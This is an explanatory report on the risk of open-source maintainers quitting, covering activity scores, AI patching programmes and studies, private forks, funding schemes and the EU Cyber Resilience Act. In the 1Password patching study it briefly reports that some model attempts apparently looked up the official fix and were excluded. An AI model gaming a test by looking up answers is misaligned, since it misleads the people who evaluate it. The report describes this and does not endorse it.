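They also tested whether the scores predict how many flaws people report in a package. The checks explained only 9% to 12% of the variation, and packages with higher overall scores had more reported flaws. That may be because people look harder at well-run, popular projects, and a neglected package can have a clean record because nobody has examined it. *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022) describes the same weakness in the check for known flaws, which gives 10 to a package with no recorded flaws and 9 to one with a single flaw that attackers can exploit. Neither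 paper tested whether the scores predict that a maintainer will quit.

Tsakpinis and colleagues forecast the Maintained score one to six months ahead for 3,220 repositories behind important Python packages. They predicted whether the score would be low, moderate or high with about 95% accuracy, compared with 47% for always guessing the most common level.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because the score covers 90 days, so two-thirds of the activity behind next month's score has already happened. Assuming that the score won't change might work nearly as well, but the researchers didn't test that. When they predicted whether the score would rise, fall or stay the same, accuracy dropped to about 80%, compared with 63% for always guessing the most common answer. Their data also end in 2023, before coding agents were common.

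Some companies instead check whether they have the latest version of each package. This check misses abandoned packages, which never get a newer version and so always appear up to date. Panter and Eisty (2026), in *MALTA*, scored 11,047 packages from Debian, a version of Linux, mainly on recent commits and on how maintainers handled pull requests. Of the packages that looked low-risk by version number, 62% were high-risk by this score.

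But their score flags many packages. When Panter and Eisty hid which repositories owners had archived, the score still rated 91% of those as high-risk, along with 55% of the others. Only about one in eleven of the packages it flagged was in an archived repository. Many of the rest may also be abandoned, since owners often don't archive abandoned projects, but others may just be finished. A company could use such a score to decide which packages to look at first, but not which to replace.

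### The odds of losing a maintainer

Suppose a company's software has 1,100 components, and 60 of them are in critical products and have a single maintainer. If each maintainer has a 5% chance of stopping in a given year, the company should expect 60 × 0.05 = 3 losses a year. The chance of at least one is

*1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%*

At 8%, the company should expect 4.8 losses and is almost certain to have at least one. The 5% rate is an illustration, about twice the yearly rate that Miller and colleagues' npm study implies. Three losses mean three packages that the company has to replace, repair or decide to live with, not three break-ins.

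The average of three losses a year holds whether or not the maintainers' decisions are connected. The 95% chance of losing at least one package holds only if maintenance of each package stops or continues independently of the others, which is unlikely. Some of the 60 packages probably share a maintainer, as many npm packages do. If 15 people maintained four each, the company would still lose three packages a year on average, but the chance of losing any in a given year would fall to 54%, and the losses would come four at a time.

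AI could have the same effect on maintainers who have never met. A new agent might keep readers away from everyone's documentation in the same year, or a new scanner might send all of them hundreds of bug reports. Suppose that in nine years out of ten each maintainer has a 2% chance of stopping, and in the tenth a change like this raises it to 32%. The long-run average is still 5%, but the risk looks very different:

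| | Independent decisions | One bad year in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average losses a year | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of at least one loss in a year | 95% | 73% |
| Chance of ten or more losses in a year | Less than 0.1% | 10% |

In the bad year, the company would lose about 19 of its 60 packages. Other companies would lose many of the same ones and compete for the same programmers to replace them. A company that had budgeted for three replacements would have enough money in most years but far too little in that one.

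### Finished packages and tired maintainers

Scores based on recent activity underrate packages that need no more work. If Ana's forty lines work, she may have no reason to change them for a year, and address-parser would then score 0. Low scores are common even among important packages. In Tsakpinis and colleagues' sample, 48% of monthly scores were 2 or lower.

A programmer can often settle the question by reading the code, which doesn't take long for a package this small. The main things to check are whether the package handles text that strangers type, as address-parser does, and whether anyone would respond if someone found a flaw.

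The opposite mistake, rating a package as well maintained when its maintainer is about to quit, is harder to catch because that maintainer can look very active. cURL's team did easily enough work this autumn to get the top score, but that work was wearing them out. A score would also have counted the XZ Utils attacker as an active maintainer.

The score is also slow to change. If Ana made 13 commits on her last day, address-parser would keep a perfect 10 for almost three months after she left. An AI agent committing through her account could keep it there longer.

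No public data would show that Ana had been offered a demanding new job. The company could write to the maintainers of its 60 critical packages and ask whether they plan to continue and what would help. That would take one employee a day or two. But if 3,000 companies used address-parser and all of them wrote to Ana, spending five minutes on each reply would take up her five hours a week for nearly a year.

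## Whether firms can replace lost maintainers with AI or their own staff

If Ana replies that she is leaving, the delivery company will still have address-parser's code and the right to change it. It may hardly need her if an AI agent can repair the code when it breaks. This is the strongest objection to the warning about maintainers giving up, because the technology that may drive some of them away could also do their work. Even Karen Sandler, who worries about how AI companies use open-source code, told Learner that the tools could let anybody change the software they rely on.

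The company could keep its own repaired copy, have an agent write a replacement, pay a vendor for support, or hire Ana. The first two options depend heavily on how well AI repairs code.

### How well AI repairs open-source code

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, to test whether AI can find and patch software flaws. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked without human help on real open-source programs in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), submitting patches in 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted, and wrote 11 patches for them.

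DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any success as a task, including proving that a flaw exists or assessing a bug report, so $152 isn't the cost of a repair. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched, although much of that paid for seven teams to do the same work. All 11 patches for real flaws were in Java programs. The systems also found six real flaws in programs written in C, the language of cURL and nginx, but patched none.

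Those systems are now more than a year old. The teams went on to use them outside the contest, and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Meanwhile, three AI companies had started larger programmes:

- Google DeepMind (2025) built CodeMender, an agent that writes patches. People review each patch before sending it to a project.
- OpenAI runs Patch the Planet with the security company Trail of Bits, whose engineers spend a week on each project, using AI to find flaws and write patches.
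- Anthropic (2026) uses its models to find flaws, reports them to maintainers and counts how many the maintainers fix, whoever writes the fix.

| Programme | Date of count | Flaws reported | Fixes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMender | October 2025 | No figure | 72 |
| Patch the Planet | Early November 2026 | 2,055 | 472 (23%) |
| Anthropic | 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 (12%) |

Only CodeMender's total is close to a count of repairs by AI, and it is the oldest and smallest of the three. The engineers at Patch the Planet had written 679 patches. Projects had accepted 472 and had not yet decided on the other 207. Because these add up to the total, the count includes no rejected patches and can't give an acceptance rate. Trail of Bits notes that the 2,055 reports include some that people closed after a first look, so the share of real flaws fixed must be higher than 23%.

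One maintainer wrote that the findings from Patch the Planet were all correct and came with working patches that needed only minor tweaks. But Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, and experienced engineers had prepared the patches, so the comment doesn't show how well an agent would do alone.

Anthropic's lower share is mostly due to a shortage of people. Its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Some reports were only days old at the time of the count. Anthropic's earlier *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

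Companies can fix their own code much faster than code that volunteers maintain. Anthropic's customers used one of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the speed largely to not having to wait for volunteers. This supports keeping a private copy, which the delivery company could repair without asking anyone. But Anthropic sells the tool, and the number of patches doesn't show how many were correct.

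### How often the patches are right

*How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), by researchers at the password manager company 1Password, tests how well AI models can patch six serious flaws in programs such as Linux and Chrome. The official fix for each flaw changed the code in several places. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made 6,480 attempts to patch the flaws, and the researchers excluded 400 in which a model appeared to have looked for the official fix.

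| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without other harm | 26% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed something else | 20% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 54% |

The first group rose to only 31% when the models had carefully checked information about the flaw, and fell to 15% when they had wrong information. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked the known attack but left the dangerous code in place, where a different attack might reach it.

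The researchers deliberately picked difficult repairs, so these figures are not a forecast for address-parser. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, explains that the two models also graded the patches, and people reviewed disagreements. Critics told 1Password that its restrictions on time, cost and tools may have held the models back. Both models now have stronger successors.

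An attempt cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. Ten attempts with Opus would cost about $28, and two or three might be good. If a programmer who earns $100 an hour needed half an hour to check each attempt, checking all ten would cost $500.

Later evidence, including the 1Password study published in August, mostly supports Stenberg's remark in July that AI is better at finding problems than at fixing them. In November, Stenberg found that most fixes for the scanner's 45 reports to cURL still took human effort. Finding flaws also takes effort. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

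Stenberg's remark needs some updating. Anthropic told 1Password that models now generate patches faster than anyone can verify them. A plausible fix costs a few dollars, and most of the expense is in checking whether it works. Tools that test their own patches could reduce that expense. Google has offered CodeMender to customers since July, and Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* that the tool builds and runs attacks to confirm that a flaw is exploitable. Running a similar attack after the repair would catch a patch that doesn't fix the flaw, but not one that breaks something else.

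### Years of maintenance

All these results concern single repairs, as do those of an older test. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and two small models on 212 changes to open-source projects. The typical bug fix was only four lines long, and success rates ranged from 0% to 60% depending on the project. Current models are far stronger, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest.

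In such tests, every attempt starts from code that people have kept in order. An agent that looked after address-parser for five years would have to build on its own earlier patches, including the fragile ones. Suppose it makes 20 changes in that time, each with a 95% chance of being right, and nobody catches the mistakes. The chance that all 20 are right is

*0.95^20 ≈ 36%*

At 99% per change, it would be 82%. An agent might do better if it found its own mistakes later, or worse if one bad change made another more likely. Capable coding agents are too new for anyone to have watched one maintain a package for five years.

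### Private forks and rewrites

Keeping a private fork of address-parser is fairly easy. The delivery company copies the code, fixes it and changes a setting so that redirect-handler and map-drawer use its copy. Much of the work in forking an active project is merging in new versions, which the company doesn't have to do because Ana has left.

Maintaining a fork of a forty-line package might take an afternoon a year. A larger package might take 50 hours, or $5,000 at $100 an hour, every year the company uses the fork. A company that lost three maintainers a year and forked a package of that larger size each time would have 15 forks after five years and would pay $75,000 a year to maintain them.

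A fork can lose its maintainer, just as the original package can. If one programmer looks after all 15 of a company's forks and then resigns, none of them has a maintainer. The company may also miss warnings about flaws that other people find, because those warnings name the original package and a scanner may not recognize a renamed copy.

A rewrite can leave the company with less code to maintain, because an agent could write only the functions that redirect-handler and map-drawer call, perhaps ten lines instead of forty. The main danger is that the rewrite drops something the old code did for a good reason. For example, Ana may have added an odd-looking line years ago after somebody reported a problem with Irish postcodes. The company can easily check for this by running both versions on a million past addresses and comparing the results.

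That check works poorly for code that has to resist attackers, who choose inputs that never occur in ordinary use. Anthropic's Glasswing report describes a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library known for its security, that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. If specialists overlooked that flaw, the delivery company's programmers would probably overlook a similar one in an agent's version. Rewriting makes sense for small, simple packages but is a bad idea for encryption.

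Whether the company uses AI or its own staff, it needs someone who understands the code. Otherwise, as Stenberg told Learner, it has to "rely on the AI to fix all of the problems" from then on. It would then depend on an AI company instead of Ana, and that company can raise its prices or withdraw a model.

### Paying for support or hiring the maintainer

A support vendor maintains a package for many customers. If a vendor spent $150,000 a year on a package and 500 customers split the cost evenly, each would pay $300 a year plus the vendor's profit. Companies that stayed on Ingress NGINX could get security fixes this way. But vendors need enough customers to make the work worthwhile, and some address-parser users wouldn't look for a vendor because they don't know they have the package.

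The contract may also cover less than the customer assumes. ActiveState, which sells maintained versions of open-source packages, measures its repair deadline from when a "community-approved fix" becomes available. This deadline is useful if Ana has published a fix and the delivery company is slow to install it. If she has left and nobody else produces an accepted fix, the deadline may never start. A company that buys support because it fears losing maintainers should therefore ask whether the vendor will write fixes itself.

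A firm that hires a project's maintainer keeps the person who already knows the code working on it. Rich Harris created Svelte, a tool for building websites, and has worked on it as an employee of the hosting company Vercel since 2021. The employer gets someone who can fix problems quickly and has a say in what the project does next. Every other user gets the fixes too.

This costs a full salary, perhaps $150,000 a year, which few companies could justify for one small package. Paying Ana for two hours a week would cost about $10,000 a year at $100 an hour. She may still say no, especially if she is leaving because she has a demanding new job or is tired of the package. If she accepts, the package will then depend on the company's budget as well as on her.

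### What a maintainer does besides writing code

Much of Ana's work is making decisions. Suppose a user wants address-parser to remove the space from British postcodes. An agent could do this in a minute, but the change would break every program that expects the space. Ana has to decide whose needs matter more, and she may remember why she chose to include the space. One maintainer in Patch the Planet wrote that other AI-generated reports were usually right that a bug existed but "almost always wrong about the security model", meaning what the project is supposed to protect against.

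With a private fork, the delivery company avoids most of these decisions. It only has to meet its own needs, so it can remove the space or refuse every request for new features. A private fork therefore takes less work to maintain than the public package.

Handling a serious flaw is different because the flaw affects people outside the company, so a maintainer may have to coordinate with several other organizations before announcing it. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes such a case in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. A security firm used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw, which another firm discovered independently. PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release, while outside companies helped prepare protections before the announcement. The whole effort took two months.

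The right to publish is the hardest part to replace, since only Ana's account can release a repaired address-parser on npm. If an agent had access to the account, companies would still have to trust whoever controlled the agent not to misuse it. Ana could hand the account to a careful successor before she leaves, which would take her an hour and might help other companies more than private forks would.

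### Five hundred firms fixing the same package

Suppose 500 companies use a larger package whose maintainer has left, and each spends $5,000 a year on a private fork. Together they spend $2.5 million a year, mostly to fix the same bugs, when one maintainer might do the work for $150,000.

Forks would cost no more than the maintainer if each one cost

*$150,000 ÷ 500 = $300 a year*

which is 94% less than $5,000.

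| Yearly cost of each fork | Cost to all 500 firms | Compared with one maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $2.5 million | 16.7 times as much |
| $1,000 | $500,000 | 3.3 times as much |
| $300 | $150,000 | The same |
| $100 | $50,000 | A third |

At $100 an hour, $300 pays for three hours of a programmer's time. An agent could probably write a year's fixes for a small part of that, but three hours isn't long for the programmer to check and install them and read about new flaws. The limit also falls as more companies use the package. With 3,000 companies, it would be $50 per company, which pays for half an hour.

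AI would presumably make the maintainer cheaper too. If it halved both costs, 500 forks at $2,500 each would still cost 16.7 times as much as one maintainer at $75,000, though the waste in dollars would be smaller. The ratio may not matter much to any one company, because spending $2,500 on its own fork may well be easier than persuading 499 others to share a maintainer.

Even a fork that cost nothing would protect only the company that has it. If the delivery company finds a flaw in address-parser and repairs its private copy, everyone else still has the flaw. Open-source licences generally allow a company to keep such a repair private, provided it uses the changed code only internally.

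Publishing the delivery company's repair would be more generous, but it could put others at risk if nobody can release it on npm, because the repair would be a public clue to the flaw. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that agents can turn such clues into a working attack, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

The delivery company could be among the victims. Its payment system may come from a vendor whose software contains the original address-parser, and the company can't replace a package in code it doesn't control.

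## Who pays for maintenance and what the law requires of firms

Five hundred companies with private forks of the same package would save money by sharing one maintainer, but each has a reason not to pay. On the figures above, a fork costs a company $5,000 a year, while an equal share of a maintainer who costs $150,000 is $300. The maintainer publishes every fix, so a company that doesn't pay still gets it, and the work would continue without that company's share. The table shows what one company spends in a year.

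| | Enough others pay | Too few others pay |
|---|---|---|
| It pays its share | $300 | $5,300 |
| It pays nothing | $0 | $5,000 |

The company saves $300 by not paying, whatever the others do. If all 500 reason this way, nobody hires the maintainer and each spends $5,000. Economists call this the free-rider problem. A scheme that returned the money unless enough companies joined would remove the risk of paying $300 and still spending the $5,000, but a company could still hope that the others would pay for the maintainer.

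A company with a large enough stake may pay the whole bill itself, as Shopify now does for Tailwind. The problem is worst for packages that thousands of companies each depend on a little. Paying Ana $10,000 a year for address-parser would cost 3,000 companies $3.33 each, but approving a new supplier costs a company far more than that, and most of the 3,000 don't know they use the package.

### What companies pay now

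Together, companies put a lot into open source. *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024* (Carter and Woodward, 2024) describes a survey of 501 organizations by GitHub, the Linux Foundation and researchers at Harvard. The respondents invested $1.7 billion a year, from which the researchers estimated that all organizations invest $7.7 billion a year. That is nearly twice what Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated it would cost to write the most widely used open-source software once. The $7.7 billion estimate may be too high, because the survey went out through GitHub's and the Linux Foundation's mailing lists, which probably overrepresent companies that care about open source.

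About 86% of the investment was working time, from the organizations' own employees and contractors. Employees presumably work mostly on projects their employer has noticed, which rarely include a package like address-parser. The respondents also gave $162 million in cash, divided as follows:

| Recipient | Share of cash |
|---|---|
| Contractors | 57% |
| Foundations, projects and communities | 37% |
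| Maintainers | 4% |
| Bounties | 1% |

The maintainers' 4% is about $6.5 million, or less than half a cent of every dollar the respondents invested. Some of the contractors may also be maintainers, so their share is probably higher. The cash figures are not entirely consistent, because the 14% that wasn't working time would come to $238 million, but the maintainers' share is tiny either way.

The Open Source Pledge is one attempt to pay maintainers more directly. Its members promise to pay at least $2,000 a year for each developer they employ. According to the Pledge's *Member Companies*, members paid $4.6 million in the past year and $9.2 million since the scheme began. The 37 members are mostly small and together employ only about 800 developers. Four of them (Sentry, Posit, HeroDevs and CodeRabbit) paid two-thirds of the past year's money.

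GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund gives each project security training and $10,000, of which $6,000 comes during a three-week course and the rest at two check-ins over the following year. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) reports that the first three rounds covered 138 projects, and its *What 50 open source projects taught us about security in the AI era* reports that a fourth added 50. For Ana, $10,000 would pay for two hours a week for a year, though the fund is meant to pay for security work. Each project can also get $100,000 of credit for Microsoft's cloud computers, according to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, but that would be of little use to a maintainer of forty lines of code.

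Alpha-Omega, a security programme within the Linux Foundation, makes fewer and much larger grants. It spent $5.8 million on 14 projects in 2025, according to OpenSSF (2026). Some of these grants pay for security engineers who work inside a project or foundation. Alpha-Omega reports that one such grant helped Drupal, a system for building websites, deal with 256 security advisories in five months.

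The largest public programme of this kind is Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which paid the three Log4j maintainers. In November 2024, Groh and Krakenbürger reported in *The Sovereign Tech Fund* that it had invested over €23.5 million and that applicants had asked for €114 million. A later announcement, *The Sovereign Tech Fund invests in Scala*, gives a total of about €34 million for 95 projects since October 2022, including €377,300 for the programming language Scala. The total in Nestor's *KDE Receives Over €1M from Sovereign Tech Fund for Software Development* (2026), €24.6 million for more than 60 projects, appears to be an older count.

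| Programme | Money | Projects | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's fund, fourth round | $500,000 | 50 | $10,000 |
| Alpha-Omega, 2025 | $5.8 million | 14 | $414,000 |
| Sovereign Tech Fund, since October 2022 | €34 million | 95 | €358,000 |

### How much reaches small volunteer packages

Nobody publishes the total funding for small packages with volunteer maintainers, but the funding programmes' rules show how hard it is for these maintainers to get money. According to the Sovereign Tech Agency's *Sovereign Tech Fund*, applicants must propose more than €50,000 of work, and about six months pass before a contract can start. Ana could meet two of the fund's criteria by showing that companies in many industries use address-parser and that nobody pays for it, but she doesn't have €50,000 of work to propose. GitHub's fund suits her better, and its fourth round included small libraries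 such as termcolor, which colours text.

Companies can also divide their money among maintainers automatically. Whitacre (2026) reports in *Another year, another $750,000 to Open Source maintainers* that Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, committed $750,000 for 2025. Half went through thanks.dev, a service that looks at a company's dependencies and pays their maintainers. Another 29% went to foundations and similar organizations. Whitacre, who worked for Sentry at the time, also writes that Microsoft has stopped adding features to GitHub Sponsors, which people use to pay maintainers directly.

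Automatic division does reach obscure packages, but with very small sums. Keygen, a software company with two developers, gave away $9,541.58 in 2025 and published every payment. Of this, $1,151.58 went to eleven recipients through thanks.dev. Three of them got 89% of the thanks.dev money, five got less than $10 each, and the smallest payment was $1.42. But if 3,000 companies each gave a maintainer $4.22 a year, the maintainer would receive over $12,000 a year, more than enough to pay for Ana's two hours a week.

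Paying many such maintainers would cost relatively little. About 6,500 of npm's most downloaded packages have a single maintainer, and paying $10,000 a year for each package would come to $65 million a year. That is less than 1% of the $7.7 billion companies already invest, and many of these maintainers look after several packages, so they might need less per package. Paying maintainers of packages on other registries would add to the total. The difficulty is getting thousands of companies to pay and finding the right people to receive the money.

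European governments may pay for more of this maintenance. OpenForum Europe's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Public Support Letter* (2026) calls for an EU fund modelled on Germany's, with at least €350 million over seven years. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is already running a pilot. In its *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey*, open until 30 November, it asked people to name one to three important projects, and the answers will help it decide what to fund. A survey is a poor way to find packages that almost nobody has heard of, so the agency would also need to count dependencies.

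The EU has spent larger sums on open source before, but mostly to create software. Since 2018, its Next Generation Internet programme has put about €190 million into more than 1,700 small projects to develop new internet technologies, according to the European Commission. That averages about €112,000 per project. The EU's new open-source strategy comes with €2 billion over seven years, according to the blog post *Europe turns to Open Source for independence*. It is unclear how much of that will pay for maintenance.

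### How much AI-mediated users would have to bring in

Koren and colleagues calculate how far developers' rewards could fall before developers started fewer projects. AI agents make building cheaper, so developers can accept somewhat less. In the economists' notation, π is the reward per user, π₀ is what it was before AI agents, and v is the share of users who go through an agent. Developers start at least as many projects as before if

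*π/π₀ ≥ (1 − v)^ω*

The exponent ω (omega) combines the parameters of the model described earlier:

*ω = (1/θ) ÷ (1/β + 1/σ − 1/γ) = (1/3) ÷ (3 + 2/3 − 1/3) = 0.1*

The numerator of this fraction reflects how much agents increase the usefulness of each package. The denominator, about 3.3, is the ratio of how strongly developers respond to a change in rewards to how strongly they respond to an equal change in their tools' productivity, so more productive tools can make up for only a small loss in rewards. At v = 0.7, the limit is 0.3^0.1 ≈ 0.89, so if the average user used to be worth $1, that average must stay at 89 cents or more.

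The 30% of users who still work with packages directly bring in $1 each, which adds 30 cents to the average. The other 59 cents must come from the 70% who use agents, so each of them has to bring in 59/70 of a dollar, or about 84 cents.

The 84% mentioned earlier comes from a different case, in which AI-mediated users bring in nothing but developers get part of their reward from grants, contracts and the like. If that part is α (alpha), the average reward is α plus 30% of the rest:

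*α + 0.3 × (1 − α) ≥ 0.89*

This gives α ≥ 0.84. The number is the same in both cases because the gap to fill is the same. A mixture could also fill it. If half the reward came from grants and contracts, AI-mediated users would have to bring in about 68% of what direct users do towards the other half.

Koren and colleagues think enterprise and foundation money falls well short of 84% in many parts of open source. They haven't measured the share, and it can't be calculated from the funding survey because the survey leaves out sales, reputation and the pleasure of the work.

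The 84% is also a demanding target, because it preserves the number of projects that developers start. The paper's formulas give other thresholds for other aims:

| Aim, with 70% of users going through agents | Average reward per user | What an AI-mediated user must bring in |
|---|---|---|
| As many released packages as before | $1.00 | 100% |
| As many projects started as before | 89 cents | 84% |
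| Users as well off as before | 55 cents | 35% |

At 35%, developers would release only 55% as many packages, but agents would make each one so much more useful that the average user would be no worse off. In the economists' model, users would therefore be fine with a much smaller change in payments than the drastic one their title suggests open source needs to survive. A company that runs one of the lost packages could still be worse off, because the model assumes that it can switch to another at no cost.

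### A Spotify for open source

Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies cover the shortfall. A coding agent already has a record of the packages it imports, so its maker could set aside part of its subscription income and divide it among maintainers by use, much as Spotify pays musicians. They expect this to cost little compared with running the AI models. A handful of AI companies would collect the money from their customers, so nobody would have to ask thousands of companies for $3.33 each.

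Hackaday objected that the comparison with Spotify is "painfully apt". It wrote that about 80% of Spotify's artists rarely have their tracks played and earn almost nothing, and it expected the same result for open source because AI models favour well-known packages.

The more concentrated the use of packages is, the less most maintainers would get. Suppose an AI company shares $10 million among 100,000 packages. If use were spread as in the economists' model, the top 100 packages would get about 3% of the money, and the rest would average $97 each. If use were as concentrated as the possible harm from lost maintenance on PyPI, the top 100 would get 82%, or $82,000 each, and the rest would average $18.

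Paying very little to the maintainer of a rarely used package hurts the maintainer more than it hurts companies, because few companies depend on the package, though it might discourage the new projects that the economists worry about. Whether the scheme counts indirect dependencies matters more to companies. An agent might choose map-drawer for a thousand programs and never choose address-parser, even though all thousand contain it. If the AI company paid only for the packages its agent selects, Ana would get nothing. If it paid for everything in the lock file, she would get as much as the maintainer of map-drawer, for a much smaller package. The economists write both of packages that assistants "import" and of packages that agents load, so it is unclear whether indirect dependencies would count.

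Any system that pays by use would also invite cheating. Someone could split one package into ten to collect ten payments, or make a popular package depend on their own. They could also run agents that install their package all day. Download counts are easy to inflate, and researchers have done it for an experiment. The economists suggest using audited data, which would help against false counts but not against split packages. A package with a steady income would also be more attractive to steal.

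AI companies could pay less by having agents write code instead of importing it. In Amplifying's tests, one recent model already did this for about a fifth of the features it added. Ana would also be paid for address-parser's use even if she had stopped maintaining it, unless the scheme checked that somebody still answered security reports.

No AI company appears to have tried the idea. A couple of years earlier, Whitacre proposed a similar line item for open source on big cloud companies' invoices and discussed it with a few candidates. Those talks showed that the "coordination and will" the economists call for are hard to secure. Whitacre also quotes Mitchell Hashimoto, who doubts that companies will ever pay enough "unless it is forced, taxed".

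### Whether a shared interest is enough

Julian Gericke of LSD Open is more optimistic. He told TechCentral that companies won't let open source collapse because too many of them would lose out. AI companies need open-source code to run their products and train their models, so he expects them to keep important projects alive, if necessary by building AI tools to maintain them.

AI companies have since done some of this. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation manage the money, which is more than twice what Alpha-Omega spent on projects in 2025, although the Linux Foundation did not announce how many years it has to last. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also run the programmes described earlier that find or repair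 flaws, which is close to what Gericke predicted.

The $12.5 million is a small sum for the companies that gave it. Google owns DeepMind and Microsoft owns GitHub, so five corporate groups gave an average of $2.5 million each. At $150,000 a year, the total would pay 83 maintainers for one year. None of these companies is a member of the Open Source Pledge, which would require a company with 10,000 developers to give at least $20 million a year. They may pay for more open-source work through their own employees, which is how most companies contribute.

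The Linux Foundation says the grants are specifically meant to help maintainers who face more security findings than they can handle, many of them from automated systems. So the AI companies are partly paying for work that AI created. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said in the same announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem" and that projects also need people to help sort reports.

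Gericke is right that these companies want open source to survive, but the 500 companies with forks also want their package to survive. Companies with a shared interest are more likely to pay when there are few of them and each has a lot to lose. Five groups can agree on a joint grant in a way that 500 or 3,000 companies can't. So AI companies may well keep paying for the security of well-known projects. Ordinary enterprises have much less reason to pay for little-known packages, unless a law makes neglecting them more expensive.

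### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, makes manufacturers responsible for the security of products they sell in the EU, including the parts they didn't write. It covers software and devices that connect to other devices or networks. The EU adopted it in October 2024. Duties to report attacks began on 11 September 2026, and nearly everything else applies from 11 December 2027.

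A manufacturer is whoever puts the product on the market under its own name, and free products count if they are part of a business. The delivery company's parcel-tracking page is an ordinary website, so it probably falls outside the Act. If the company also offers customers a tracking app, it is probably a manufacturer. The vendor of its payment system is probably one too, if the delivery company runs that software on its own computers. From December 2027, that vendor will have to deal with flaws in its copy of address-parser.

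Article 13 sets out several duties for components:

- The manufacturer must take care that components from others don't weaken the product's security, and the article explicitly includes open-source components that nobody sells. The Act's introduction suggests checking whether a component gets regular security updates and whether public databases list flaws in it.
- If the manufacturer finds a flaw in a component, it must tell whoever maintains the component and fix the flaw in its own product.
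- If it has written a fix, it must share the code with the maintainer.
- It must handle flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years.

The Act addresses a weakness of private forks by requiring manufacturers to share their fixes. Everyone benefits as long as somebody is there to publish them. If Ana has left, the manufacturer has nobody to send a fix to and still has to repair its own copy for the rest of the support period.

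The Act also requires a machine-readable SBOM covering "at the very least the top-level dependencies". For the tracking app, those are data-fetcher and map-drawer. A list that meets this minimum could omit address-parser, although the manufacturer would still be responsible for flaws in address-parser. Manufacturers don't have to publish their SBOMs, so the delivery company may have to negotiate with its payment vendor to see one.

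The reporting duties apply when a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product:

| Deadline | What the manufacturer sends |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of it | An early warning |
| 72 hours after learning of it | A fuller notification |
| 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | A final report |

Manufacturers must send the reports to a national security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users. Similar deadlines apply to serious security incidents, with the final report due a month after the 72-hour notification. These duties cover products already on the market, while most other duties apply only to products that manufacturers sell from December 2027 or change substantially after that.

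The Act requires a vendor to report a flaw only when there is reliable evidence that someone has used it against a system without the owner's permission. A vendor whose product contained Ingress NGINX in November 2026 therefore had no duty to report the new nginx flaws just because a working attack had been published on GitHub. If it learned that attackers had used one of the flaws to break into a customer's system through its product, it had 24 hours to send a warning.

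A company that breaks the main security or reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### What the Act asks of maintainers

Ana has none of these duties because she publishes address-parser without making money from it. Donations don't affect her exemption if she isn't trying to make a profit, but selling support for more than it costs her could. A maintainer who starts charging companies should therefore check whether the Act now treats the package as a commercial product. The Act's introduction also excludes people who contribute code to projects that aren't their responsibility.

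The Act creates a category between volunteers and manufacturers, called open-source software stewards. A steward is an organization, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use but isn't its manufacturer. Individuals can't be stewards. Stewards must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that they are involved in development, report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The Act exempts them from fines. The article on stewards applies from December 2027.

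None of this requires a company to pay Ana, but it does make an abandoned package more expensive for companies that sell software, because they can no longer ignore its flaws for free. Some of the 500 companies in the table would have preferred to spend neither $300 nor $5,000 on the package. The manufacturers among them no longer have that option, so they have more reason to look for a cheaper way to get fixes, such as sharing a maintainer. But each would still save $300 if the others paid for the maintainer.

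The Act could also add to maintainers' work. If 3,000 manufacturers each ask Ana how she handles security reports, she will get as many letters as before, now from companies that need an answer for their files. Article 25 may help, because it allows the European Commission to set up voluntary programmes that certify the security of open-source components, so that one assessment could serve every manufacturer. Someone would still have to pay for the assessment, and the companies that rely on it would still have a reason to leave that to others.

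### US federal rules

The United States has no general law like the Cyber Resilience Act, and its main rules cover software that the federal government buys. Under a 2021 executive order, the White House budget office in 2022 required suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices. Agencies could also choose to ask for an SBOM.

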